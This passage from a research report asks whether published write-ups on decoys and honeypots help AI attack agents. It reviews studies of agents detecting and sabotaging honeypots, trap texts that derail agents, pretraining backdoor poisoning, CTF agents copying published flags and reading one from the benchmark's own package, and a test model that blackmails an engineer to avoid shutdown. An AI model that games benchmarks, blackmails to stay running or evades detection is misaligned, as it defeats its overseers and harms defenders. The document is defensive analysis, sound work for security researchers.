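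The researchers produced the test items by asking GPT-4o to rephrase the ones they had used for training, so the attacker faced reworded versions of traps it had already seen. This made the test easier for the fine-tuned agent than new traps would have been. The test fairly measures what happens to a defender who copies the CHeaT texts and changes a few words, but it is less informative about one who uses the paper to design something new. It also makes the poor result for the agent with examples more striking, since that agent could look up traps very similar to the ones it faced.

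The small effect of the excerpts may also be specific to GPT-4o. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues repeated the tests on three other models, but their comparison table does not show how those models did without the excerpts. With the excerpts, the defence success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 48.7 per cent, and the model avoided only 7.7 per cent of genuine items. The excerpts helped it a great deal if it normally fell for traps as often as GPT-4o did, but they may have made no difference if it was already more resistant. The defence success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro was lower still, at 35.9 per cent, but that model avoided 40.5 per cent of genuine items. All four models are now old, and newer ones are likely to be better at applying a long document to a particular case.

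Some traps may work even on an agent that understands them, because they exploit the limits of its attention. In another experiment, the researchers gave PentestGPT a to-do list with one obviously valuable task, involving a set of working login details, and then kept adding irrelevant tasks. Its accuracy in choosing the right task fell from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent once the list reached roughly 60 items, even with a model that could read far longer texts. However, an attacker who knew about this trap might build a tool that trims the list.

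Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tests a newer kind of trap on newer models. The trap is a short text that touches on subjects a model refuses to discuss, so an agent that reads it often stops working. In 152 runs with five leading models, planting such a text in a decoy cut the share of agents that gained full administrator access from 57 per cent to 5 per cent. Tracebit did not warn the agents in either condition, so the result does not show how well a forewarned agent would do.

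Tracebit has published the texts for anyone to use, and it expects attackers to adapt. The obvious way is to switch to a model without the safety training that the traps rely on. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that traps of this kind are unlikely to last, because serious attackers will almost certainly use such models. An attacker would need only a rough idea of how the trap works to see why switching would help.

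### Knowing the fingerprints

Honeypot fingerprints made a much larger difference than general explanations. Cordeiro and colleagues built an attack tool called Rouxii and ran two versions of it with the same models, probes and targets. One version received only the raw results of its probes. The other version's prompt also pointed out known honeypot fingerprints in those results and gave a rule for classifying them.

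The researchers used three open models of moderate size and 11 arrangements of real and fake services, and repeated the whole set 12 times. This produced 1,544 reports, including those from two older attack tools they tested for comparison. Rouxii correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19 per cent) without the extra information and 979 (97 per cent) with it.

The rate without help varied greatly with the protocol, the language in which a service communicates.

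| Service imitated | Identified without fingerprints | Identified with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| SSH (remote login) | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| HTTP (web pages) | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| ATG (fuel tank gauges) | 5 of 216 (2%) | 214 of 216 (99%) |
| S7 (industrial controllers) | 4 of 216 (2%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Modbus (industrial controllers) | 0 of 216 (0%) | 194 of 216 (90%) |

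The models did best on common services, which their training data probably covers more fully. Without any help, Google's Gemma 4 recognised all 48 SSH honeypots it met, so the fingerprints could not improve its detection of them. None of the three models recognised any Modbus honeypots. Published fingerprints therefore help attackers most with the honeypots that models are worst at recognising unaided, which is bad for operators of factories and power stations who use Modbus honeypots.

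The two versions had almost the same evidence. At least one known sign of a honeypot appeared in nearly every case, but without an explanation the models usually failed to see what it meant. This is the reverse of the CHeaT result, in which the agent had an explanation but could not connect it to the evidence, a step that Rouxii did for its model.

The rise from 19 to 97 per cent is closer to an upper bound on what an agent gains from reading a blog post than to a measure of it. Ordinary code checked the results for fingerprints and gave the model the relevant interpretation when it had to decide. An agent that had only read about the fingerprints would have to remember them or look them up, run a probe that revealed them, and notice the match among many other details. The fingerprints also described the same three honeypot programs that the researchers had installed. A honeypot would have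 been harder to detect if the defender had changed the program or used a different one.

The low rate of false alarms was measured only on SSH, the one service for which the researchers had a real version. With the fingerprints, Rouxii mistook a real SSH service for a honeypot in 1 of 142 cases, or 0.7 per cent, compared with 7 of 142 without them. This shows that the agent had not simply become suspicious of everything, as GPT-4o did when Ayzenshteyn and colleagues instructed it to avoid traps. But every industrial service in the test was fake, so an agent that called all of them honeypots would have scored perfectly on them.

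An attacker that recognises a honeypot can also sabotage it instead of just avoiding it. The researchers let Rouxii attack the honeypots it had found, by disabling them or corrupting the information they reported. The agents with fingerprints chose to attack in 655 of 663 cases, and those without in 140 of 195. A defender whose honeypot has a public fingerprint could therefore lose the records it was meant to collect. The researchers told the honeypots' maintainers about the weaknesses before publishing, and Cowrie's developers have since fixed its main weakness.

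An attacker gains less from recognising honeypots than these figures may suggest. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how many real machines an agent could break into for a fixed amount of money. Their test network had 12 real machines and eight honeypots, and the agent ran on o3-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. Instead of telling the model about fingerprints, they gave it a tool that checked for them, based on Vetterl and Clayton's method.

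Before the agent tried to break in, the tool identified four of the eight honeypots and rejected no real machines. A simpler tool that checked only how each service identified itself caught three honeypots and wrongly rejected one real machine. A second check, which the agent ran after breaking in, separated real machines from honeypots perfectly. That result means little, because the researchers had set up the honeypots to differ from the real machines in exactly the way the check measured.

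The agent then had between $1 and $5 to spend on the language model. The table shows how many real machines it broke into, averaged over three runs.

| Budget | With honeypot detection | Equal spending on each machine | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With a $5 budget, honeypot detection let the attacker break into about 22 per cent more machines than spreading the money evenly. It made no difference at $1, when the agent could hardly afford to break into anything. The agent was capable of breaking into only four of the 12 real machines, so it had little room to do better, and three runs are too few to say much about small differences. Xie and colleagues also measured only cost, whereas a real intruder who touches a honeypot risks being caught, so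 even a detector that misses half the honeypots could help a lot.

### Knowing where the decoys are

A list of a company's decoys ought to be the most useful thing an attacker could have. One of Tracebit's experiments, which used a false list, gives indirect evidence of this.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 attacks by seven models on a mock AWS account that contained ordinary honeytokens. In some of the attacks, Tracebit added a fake report from an earlier penetration test, which said that the account's real weak points were decoys. Without the report, 39 of 40 runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek achieved at least one of the attacker's objectives. With it, only 2 of 40 did. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, although they could have exploited the targets it listed.

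These agents act on information about where decoys are, so a true list would probably help them avoid the decoys. The experiment also shows how a defender can use an attacker's knowledge against it, since the trick depends on the agent knowing what a decoy is and wanting to avoid it. An agent that had never heard of decoys would have had no reason to leave the real targets alone.

A defender could use the same idea to protect information that has already leaked. An agent that finds several contradictory lists can't rely on any of them. The trick may not last, though. Tracebit expects its research to reach models' training data soon, and a model that has learned about fake reports may start to doubt them. Tracebit also found more capable models harder to deceive. When it used all nine of its new traps together, GPT-6 Astra still achieved an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10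 and GLM in 2 of 10. The four models that had believed the report didn't achieve one in any of their 40 runs.

### Recognising a trap and using it anyway

An agent that recognises a trap often does not stay away from it, although the comparisons so far are based on the assumption that it will. *Honeyquest for LLMs*, a 2026 study from the security company Horizon3.ai, adapted a test first used on people. It showed 21 models the same 174 made-up snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and web server logs, and asked them to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The study collected 10,962 decisions.

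According to the security blogger hrbrmstr's summary of the results in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026), the models fell for about 78 per cent of the traps, compared with about 37 per cent for people. When a model's reasoning flagged something as suspicious, the model still attacked it about 73 per cent of the time. One model described a supposed password file as an obvious honeypot and carried on.

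Ayzenshteyn and colleagues saw something similar when they led agents in a loop between files. GPT-4o detected the loop but went back to the same files, explaining that it needed to double-check them.

The models in the Honeyquest test had little reason to avoid traps, since they lost nothing by marking one as worth attacking and had no operator who would be angry if they set off an alarm. They also found about 77 per cent of the real weaknesses, compared with 44 per cent for people. In the original test, decoys distracted people from real weaknesses, but the models generally marked both. An agent that attacks everything will hit both the traps and the real target, so whether the traps help depends on how quickly the defender responds.

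The Honeyquest result is hard to reconcile with Tracebit's finding that a warning made agents much less successful. Honeyquest in effect warned the models by asking them to mark traps, but most still took the bait. hrbrmstr reports that the Honeyquest researchers noticed this conflict and want further tests to explain it. One possible explanation is that Honeyquest asked for a single judgement about each snapshot, without tools or memory, whereas Tracebit's agents carried out long attacks in which small hesitations could add up. A warning might also make agents less successful without making them take the bait less often.

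Agents can also avoid decoys without recognising them, as the agent in *Optional Traps* did when it could reach a genuine leaked key. The same study tested how much a honeytoken adds once the defender has fixed the leak. When the leak remained, the agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. When the defender closed the leak, the agent stole nothing in 20 sessions. The agent also stole nothing when the defender replaced the leaked key with a honeytoken.

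The honeytoken therefore prevented no thefts beyond those already prevented by closing the leak. It did add an alarm, which identified the attacker and cut off its access in all but one session. If a forewarned attacker had avoided the honeytoken, the defender would have lost the alarm but not the records. The models were tiny by current standards, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, and the agent in this part of the study already knew where to look. But the distinction between losing an alarm and losing records matters for publication, because exposing a decoy does most damage to a defender who has no other protection.

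Companies that sell decoys report that current agents still touch them. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 attacks in November 2026 with a modified version of ARTEX, in which the agents touched a decoy every time. The median time before the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models and 12 minutes 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Thinkst reports that agents set off a new kind of decoy every time on its internal test networks, though it gives no number of runs.

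Honeytokens have been public knowledge for years, so these results suggest that general knowledge of them isn't enough to make an agent careful. But an agent that quickly opens everything it can find will touch decoys whatever it knows about them, especially if its operator cares more about speed than stealth. Tracebit and Thinkst also choose where to put the decoys in their own tests, and both benefit from high figures. The results are good evidence that today's hurried agents set off alarms, but weaker evidence of how agents would behave if an operator told them to be careful.

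Setting off an alarm does not stop an attack either. Brucato reports that in 95.9 per cent of the June test runs that ended in a compromise, decoys gave warning before the attack succeeded, typically eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. An attacker who expects defenders to take longer than that to respond may have little reason to avoid decoys.

The table sets out the main results by layer of disclosure.

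| Layer | Study | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Tularosa, 130 professional red-teamers | Less progress and more effort |
| Existence | Tracebit, ten models | Full compromise fell from 20% to 3% |
| Existence | Honeyquest for LLMs, 21 models asked to mark traps | Models still fell for about 78% of traps; no unwarned group for comparison |
| Design | Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, excerpts from the paper | Defence success fell from 83.9% to 78.1%; agent avoided 8.8% of genuine items |
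| Design | Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, instructions to avoid the traps | Defence success fell to 1.0%; agent avoided 94.1% of genuine items |
| Design | Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, fine-tuning on examples | Defence success fell to 10.7%; agent avoided 49.2% of genuine items |
| Fingerprints | Cordeiro and colleagues, three open models | Correct identification rose from 19% to 97%, with 0.7% false alarms on real SSH services |
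| Fingerprints | Xie and colleagues, detection tools | 3.66 real machines for $5, compared with 3.00 for equal spending |
| Placement | Tracebit, a false list of decoys | Runs that achieved an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 |

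## Do models learn about defences from the web?

In those experiments, the researchers gave the attackers their information through a prompt, a tool or extra training. A write-up on the open web can also reach a model through ordinary pretraining. This helps an attacker only if the model can recall what the write-up says when someone asks, and an attacking agent uses that knowledge during a break-in, when nobody has mentioned decoys.

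A model trained on Grafana Labs' post about its fake AWS keys may be unable to recall where Grafana keeps them. Even if it can recall this when asked, it may still try the first key it finds at Grafana, because nothing in its task refers to the post. Most research measures recall, which is easier to test than unprompted use.

### How a model comes to remember a fact

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears often in its training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of trivia questions, such as where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

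People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents but had little effect on those with few, which both versions mostly got wrong.

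Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how repetition has this effect. They took partly trained versions of an open model, OLMo, and inserted passages about invented people and events into the rest of its training data. The model saw some passages once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wordings. Each encounter made the model more likely to complete the fact correctly, but it then began to forget, quickly at first and then more slowly. Roughly the same share of the gain disappeared each time the number of training steps since the last encounter grew tenfold. If too much other text separates two mentions, the model loses the gain from the first before it sees the second. Chang and colleagues think this is why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train.

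Identical copies gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model generally forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. Developers also usually remove duplicate text before training. If fifty sites repost a defence write-up word for word, a model may therefore learn little more from them than from one page. News reports, talks and tutorials that explain the defence in new words give a model more chances to learn it.

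Larger models learn more from each encounter with a fact. In the same experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters gained more than one with 1 billion, while training a model for longer beforehand made no significant difference. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked what a small model learned and forgot during training, adds that frequency does not fully explain what a model learns, and that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

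Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. The accuracy of the references followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models. Near the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 8 percentage points. Ten times as many parameters raised it by 22 to 24 points in three of the four model families.

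Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with each other. Repeating a fact makes it stand out more, and facts interfere less in a larger model.

Li (2026) reached a similar result about size in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tested 201 models on increasingly obscure questions. Among models whose size is public, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Many write-ups about decoys are probably similarly obscure.

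Li also checked whether 12 models could name puzzles from Hackergame, a hacking contest with public official write-ups, run by a student group at a Chinese university. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, recognised the contest but gave the same false list of puzzles for nine different years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, listed about 19 real puzzles from 2023. Several later models could name puzzles from more than one year, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer and very large model, still gave false ones. These results are good evidence that details from a niche area of security writing can reach models. They don't show precisely when the details arrived, because GPT-4o and Claude come from different companies that may have chosen different training text. Naming a puzzle is also easier than solving it, and the models named these only when asked.

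These findings suggest that models will easily learn that decoys exist, and perhaps the fingerprints of popular honeypot programs, but will rarely retain where any particular company put its decoys.

Li distinguishes facts, which a model has to store, from skills such as reasoning, which newer models pack into fewer parameters. Nobody can work out by reasoning which of Grafana's keys are fake, so a model would have to store that fact. The design of a defence is harder to classify, because a capable model might well conclude that an unprotected file called "passwords" is too good to be true, even if it had never seen a write-up about such traps. Keeping a design out of the training data would do little to stop a model from working this out.

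### What 250 documents can plant

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that rare text leaves little trace. In this study, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere planted a backdoor in language models during pretraining. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each planted document contained normal text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

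The team trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more ordinary text. As few as 250 planted documents worked at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A defender therefore cannot assume that a few hundred pages are too small a share of a large corpus to have an effect.

But a backdoor is much easier for a model to learn than how to deal with decoys. The trigger is a distinctive phrase that always comes before the same kind of output, and the researchers tested the models with that exact phrase. A good fake key looks like any other key, so an agent that finds one gets no such reminder of what it read in training. The planted documents also demonstrated the behaviour itself, whereas a write-up describes a decoy and the model has to work out what to do when it meets one.

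It is also unclear how long such backdoors last. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours would need more documents.

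The comparison is closest for traps with fixed wording. If many defenders copy a planted note from CHeaT verbatim, and many web pages quote it as an example of a trap, the trap will contain the same words as the training text. A model could learn to link those words with deception, much as it learns a trigger. This is one more reason for defenders to reword a published text before using it, though nobody knows how many pages a model would need to learn the link.

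### Evidence from hacking contests

Hacking contests are a more direct test of whether models learn from security write-ups. In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors attack practice systems to find a hidden string called a flag, and many later publish their solutions. Researchers have turned old contests into benchmarks for AI agents, so many solutions were on the web before developers trained the models being tested.

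In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared a public benchmark with live contests that had no published solutions. They also gave one agent a web search tool and, in another test, told an agent not to use what it already knew about the challenge.

| Comparison | Solved with less access to old solutions | Solved with more access | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live contests and the public benchmark | 6.3% | 14.4% | The live challenges may have been harder |
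| Benchmark without and with web search | 12.59% | 24.07% | Search also gives ordinary technical help |
| Benchmark with and without the instruction to ignore prior knowledge | 9.7% | 13.6% | The instruction may discourage useful general knowledge |

Search made the largest difference. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions. In 63, the agent copied the flag, and in the other eight, it found a write-up and used it to work through the challenge. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. An agent that can search does not need to have learned anything in training, and it seems to use ready-made answers more than explanations. If that also holds for decoys, a page listing a company's decoys would help a searching agent more than a page explaining how they work.

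The best evidence about memory comes from telling models to ignore prior knowledge, but the difference was only 14 solved challenges out of 360 attempts. *AICrypto* (2025) tested models on 150 cryptography challenges and found no advantage on the 85 whose official solutions were online. Models tended to do slightly worse on those than on the other 65. This may be because organisers are more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, or because some solutions appeared too late to be in the training text.

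Both studies mostly concern older models. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six of the strongest available models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four widely used benchmarks. They used the record of each attempt to trace where the flag came from. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these and remembered only nine.

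Under 1 per cent of the flags came from memory, even though the challenges were well known. This is encouraging for anyone worried that models will learn where decoys are placed, because a flag, like a decoy's position, is an arbitrary detail that few web pages contain.

It provides much less evidence about designs, however. If a model had remembered the method from a write-up and carried it out, Milner and colleagues would have counted the result as a genuine solution. *CyberEvolver* (2026) had the same problem when it checked its agents' successful runs. The agents usually inspected the target, ran tools and revised their attempts before answering, so they are unlikely to have simply recalled the flag, but the paper could not rule out that the models had seen write-ups of the same challenges.

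*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) speculates that remembered methods matter a great deal, because much of penetration testing is matching what a tester sees to familiar patterns, and public blog posts, incident reports and contest walk-throughs supply those patterns. If this is right, models could learn to spot decoys in the same way, but they would have fewer examples, since people probably publish far more accounts of successful attacks than of attackers recognising a trap.

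Some developers deliberately train agents on write-ups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents trained on 6,188 selected write-ups from 543 competitions. Milner and colleagues report that in a related project, CTF-Dojo, training on 486 records of successful attempts raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. According to the survey, such gains may partly reflect familiarity with the format if the training and test challenges come from the same competitions. Still, someone who wanted an agent that avoids decoys could collect write-ups about decoys and train on those, without waiting for a general-purpose model to learn from them.

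### Knowledge that an agent does not use

A model that can answer questions about security may still fail to use that knowledge during an attack. Lee and colleagues draw this conclusion from earlier research, including a test with 3,992 technical questions based on hacking contests. Milner and colleagues cite CAIBench, a much larger collection of tests, in which models' security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

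Decoys show the same gap. Rouxii's models usually missed fingerprints until the prompt explained them, though they missed them less often on common services. GPT-4o gained little from being given excerpts of the CHeaT paper, and partial recall of the paper from training would probably have helped it even less.

Whether an agent uses a piece of information seems to depend partly on how familiar that information is. In one scenario in *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests each stage of an attack separately, the target ran JimuReport, a reporting tool built on the popular Spring Boot framework. JimuReport had publicly documented flaws that let an attacker run code on the server, but most models looked only at Spring Boot and missed them. *PentestEval* reports that models more generally tend to miss flaws in particular applications, even well-documented ones.

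Agents also have habits that their instructions do not easily change. Milner and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Lim and colleagues, who recorded 630 sessions with five agents. They found that each agent kept to a few of ten types of attack, however the researchers prompted it.

These results fit the idea that agents favour famous targets and attacks, but they don't prove it. Neither study appears to have measured how often the training text mentioned each target or attack, so the models may have chosen Spring Boot for some other reason, such as clearer search results. If the idea is right, it often helps the defender. A decoy that imitates a famous weakness would attract agents because they have read so much about it, and one more article about decoys would have to outweigh thousands that teach models to attack the real thing.

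### When training text changes behaviour

Training on documents can nevertheless change what a model does as well as what it can recall. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in invented scenarios. In one scenario, a model about to be shut down finds compromising information about an engineer that it could use for blackmail.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that models had learned from science fiction how an AI character is supposed to behave. With the help of a language model, they wrote new training documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

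The improvement also lasted through a later stage of training, in which the model learned by trial and error with rewards. The model learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because a model already gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining.

This shows that a model can read general text and later act on it in a situation the text never described. A defender could reasonably worry that enough writing about AI attackers falling into traps might make future models more careful, even around traps nobody has written about.

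The amount of text makes that less likely to happen by accident. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team used stories totalling 14 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or about 2,000 blog posts of 5,000 words each. The team wrote the stories for this purpose and trained the model on them all together, after its pretraining, whereas ordinary write-ups about decoys are scattered through a far larger corpus. Another difference is that the experiment tested whether a model behaves well, while avoiding a decoy requires an attacker to notice that something is fake.

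To keep models from learning about the test by accident, the researchers mostly experimented on ones whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Defenders who want to measure how well a published trap works have the same problem, because a model released after the write-up may have read it.

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes write-ups of decoys, then have both attack systems that contain those decoys. None of the experiments described here did this. The evidence for the view that a write-up in the training data makes an attacker harder to catch comes instead from trivia questions, hacking contests and tests of good behaviour.

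### Training models to resist a trap

A published trap can also stop working because a developer deliberately trains models to resist it. How often the write-up appears in the corpus doesn't matter in this case, since one researcher at the company can read it and create as many training examples as needed. The CHeaT paper's fine-tuning test showed that such training can work, though it also caused many false alarms.

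Developers have the strongest reason to train models to resist planted instructions, because these also endanger ordinary users. Pasquini and colleagues describe models as increasingly resistant to such instructions but do not measure how much of the improvement comes from published traps. Criminals' own attacks would have given developers plenty of examples anyway, so a trap that relies on planted instructions might have stopped working almost as quickly even if the defender had kept it secret.

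Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence on how far deliberate training carries over to new situations. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a chance to misbehave in scenarios much like the test, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

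If training against traps works the same way, examples of one published trap would protect a model from close copies of it but much less from a trap built on another idea. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training sensible for a specific jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its rules), and a developer might treat a specific planted instruction the same way. A defender who publishes one version of a trap could then still use a different one for a while.

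The texts that Tracebit plants to make a model refuse may be the next to stop working. An assistant doing legitimate work may also stop when it reads a web page on a forbidden subject, which annoys its user, so developers have a reason to fix the problem. But training the model to refuse less would also make it more useful to criminals.

Developers have less reason to train away habits that harm nobody, such as a model's writing style, which Pasquini and colleagues use to identify attackers. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the models, but the writing style still did. An attacker who reads about this trap can tell an agent in one sentence to lie about its name, but will find it harder to make the agent write like a different model.

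## Can a write-up be kept away from models?

A defender may want other defenders to read a write-up without models learning from it. The defender can ask crawler operators not to collect it, mark the text so that developers can exclude it from training, or put it behind a login. A developer can also remove such texts before training a model. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and each relies on someone else's cooperation.

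### Asking crawlers to stay away

A crawler is a program that copies web pages in bulk. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages each crawler should not copy. For example, a company could ask GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to skip its security blog while still allowing search engines to crawl it. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

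The biggest developers' training crawlers seem to obey robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, which publishes copies of the web that many developers train on, followed its instructions. But 64 per cent of the robots.txt files collected for the paper had only rules that applied to all crawlers. Blocking training crawlers with such a rule also blocks search engines, so defenders would have trouble finding the page.

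AI bots as a whole comply with robots.txt less often. *State of the AI Bots* (2025), by TollBit, a company that monitors bots and licenses web content, found that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 were for pages that robots.txt disallows, up from about 3.3 per cent earlier. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that TollBit's figure had reached 30 per cent by the fourth quarter. TollBit benefits commercially when publishers worry about bots, and its totals combine training crawlers with other AI bots.

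One of those jobs is to fetch a single page when a chatbot user asks a question. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, three of these fetchers, including ChatGPT's, opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. OpenAI and Perplexity say that the file may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and Google says that its own fetchers generally ignore it. Anthropic says that all its bots obey it. Newer fetchers can appear more compliant than they are, because sites may not have written rules for them yet.

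Robots.txt may keep a write-up out of some training corpora, but it does much less to stop an agent from reading the page during an attack. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a robots.txt line, designed by the internet company Cloudflare, that lets site owners state separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. A defender could use it to allow search and refuse training, but an attacker's agent could still find the page through search.

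Cloudflare can also block bots itself, whether or not their operators cooperate. According to PPC Land, more than 20 per cent of web domains use its network. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. Most company security blogs carry no advertisements, so their owners would have to turn the blocking on.

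Blocking has gaps too. TollBit (2026) lists companies that sell scraping services, many of which do not obey robots.txt by default. A site's settings also do not protect copies of the write-up elsewhere, or stop models from training on a news report that explains the trap in different words. Blocking can also reduce a site's human readership. PPC Land cites a study in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

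### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique code that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document in a corpus and remove it. It is unrelated to the "canary tokens" that Grafana Labs planted. Unlike a rule in robots.txt, the string stays with the text when someone copies the whole page to another site. It works only if developers search for it, and it cannot help them find a summary that omits it.

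The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models published in 2022. If a model trains on a test's questions and answers, its score may reflect memory instead of skill. BIG-bench therefore included a long code of digits and letters in its test files so that developers could filter them out of training data. People discussing the tests were supposed to include the code too. Many later tests used longer codes that contained the original, so filtering for the BIG-bench code would also remove those tests.

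If a model can recite the code, its developer almost certainly trained it on text that contained the code. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, reports that the earlier models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned the code, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it. The post followed *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, which found that Gemini 3 Pro could do this reliably.

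Marked text has therefore reached models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This does not show how much got through, because a developer could remove most marked pages and still leave enough for a model to learn the code. But a defender who needs one particular page excluded cannot rely on marking it.

The reasons for the failure may differ between companies. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied to the post that Google looks for the test questions themselves, whether or not the canary string is present. The commenter considers this stronger than filtering by canary string because it also catches unmarked copies. The post's author finds Anthropic's case more puzzling, because the company's public statements often suggest that it filters by canary string.

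Google's method may work well for tests, but it would protect write-ups about decoys only if Google also had a list of them to search for. Developers have a reason to exclude tests, since training on them makes their models' scores less meaningful, but they have no similar reason to exclude an article about fake AWS keys.

A defender also has to decide which canary string to use. Developers who filter by canary string probably know the BIG-bench one, but it appears on so many pages that a model's ability to recite it doesn't show whether the model was trained on a particular write-up. A new string would be specific to the write-up, but developers would not know to look for it. A model would also be unlikely to memorise it from a single page, so failing to recite it would not show that the page was excluded.

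Defenders could agree to put the same string in every text about decoys and ask developers to filter texts containing it out of their training data. But an attacker could then search for the string to find those texts and fine-tune a model on them.

### Logins and vetted groups

A login is stronger than a request not to crawl because the server refuses to send the page to anyone without an account. But if anyone can open an account, so can an attacker. TollBit reports that AI browsers look like human visitors in a site's logs and can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. TollBit also offers publishers a tool that tests whether scrapers can get past their paywalls.

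A vetted group admits only people an organiser has checked. This keeps its write-ups away from ordinary crawlers and an attacking agent's web searches, but every member has to keep them private. A member can leak one accidentally, for example by pasting it into a chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations. The group therefore needs rules about which AI tools members may use, as well as whom they may tell.

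Researchers have to register, for example, to download a collection of 24,453 documents on topics related to biological weapons, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used in *Deep Ignorance*. The collection and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues also chose not to release the documents they had removed from their own training data.

Restricting a collection can help even when many of its documents are public, because an attacker who wants to train a model on the subject would have to find and sort them again. The booby-trapped items released with CHeaT are such a collection, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues could have required registration to download them while publishing the paper openly. Registration would not have stopped a determined attacker from applying under a false identity.

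It is unclear how well computer security's vetted groups keep material out of training data. Biologists have more experience with tiered access to sensitive data.

### Filtering by the developer

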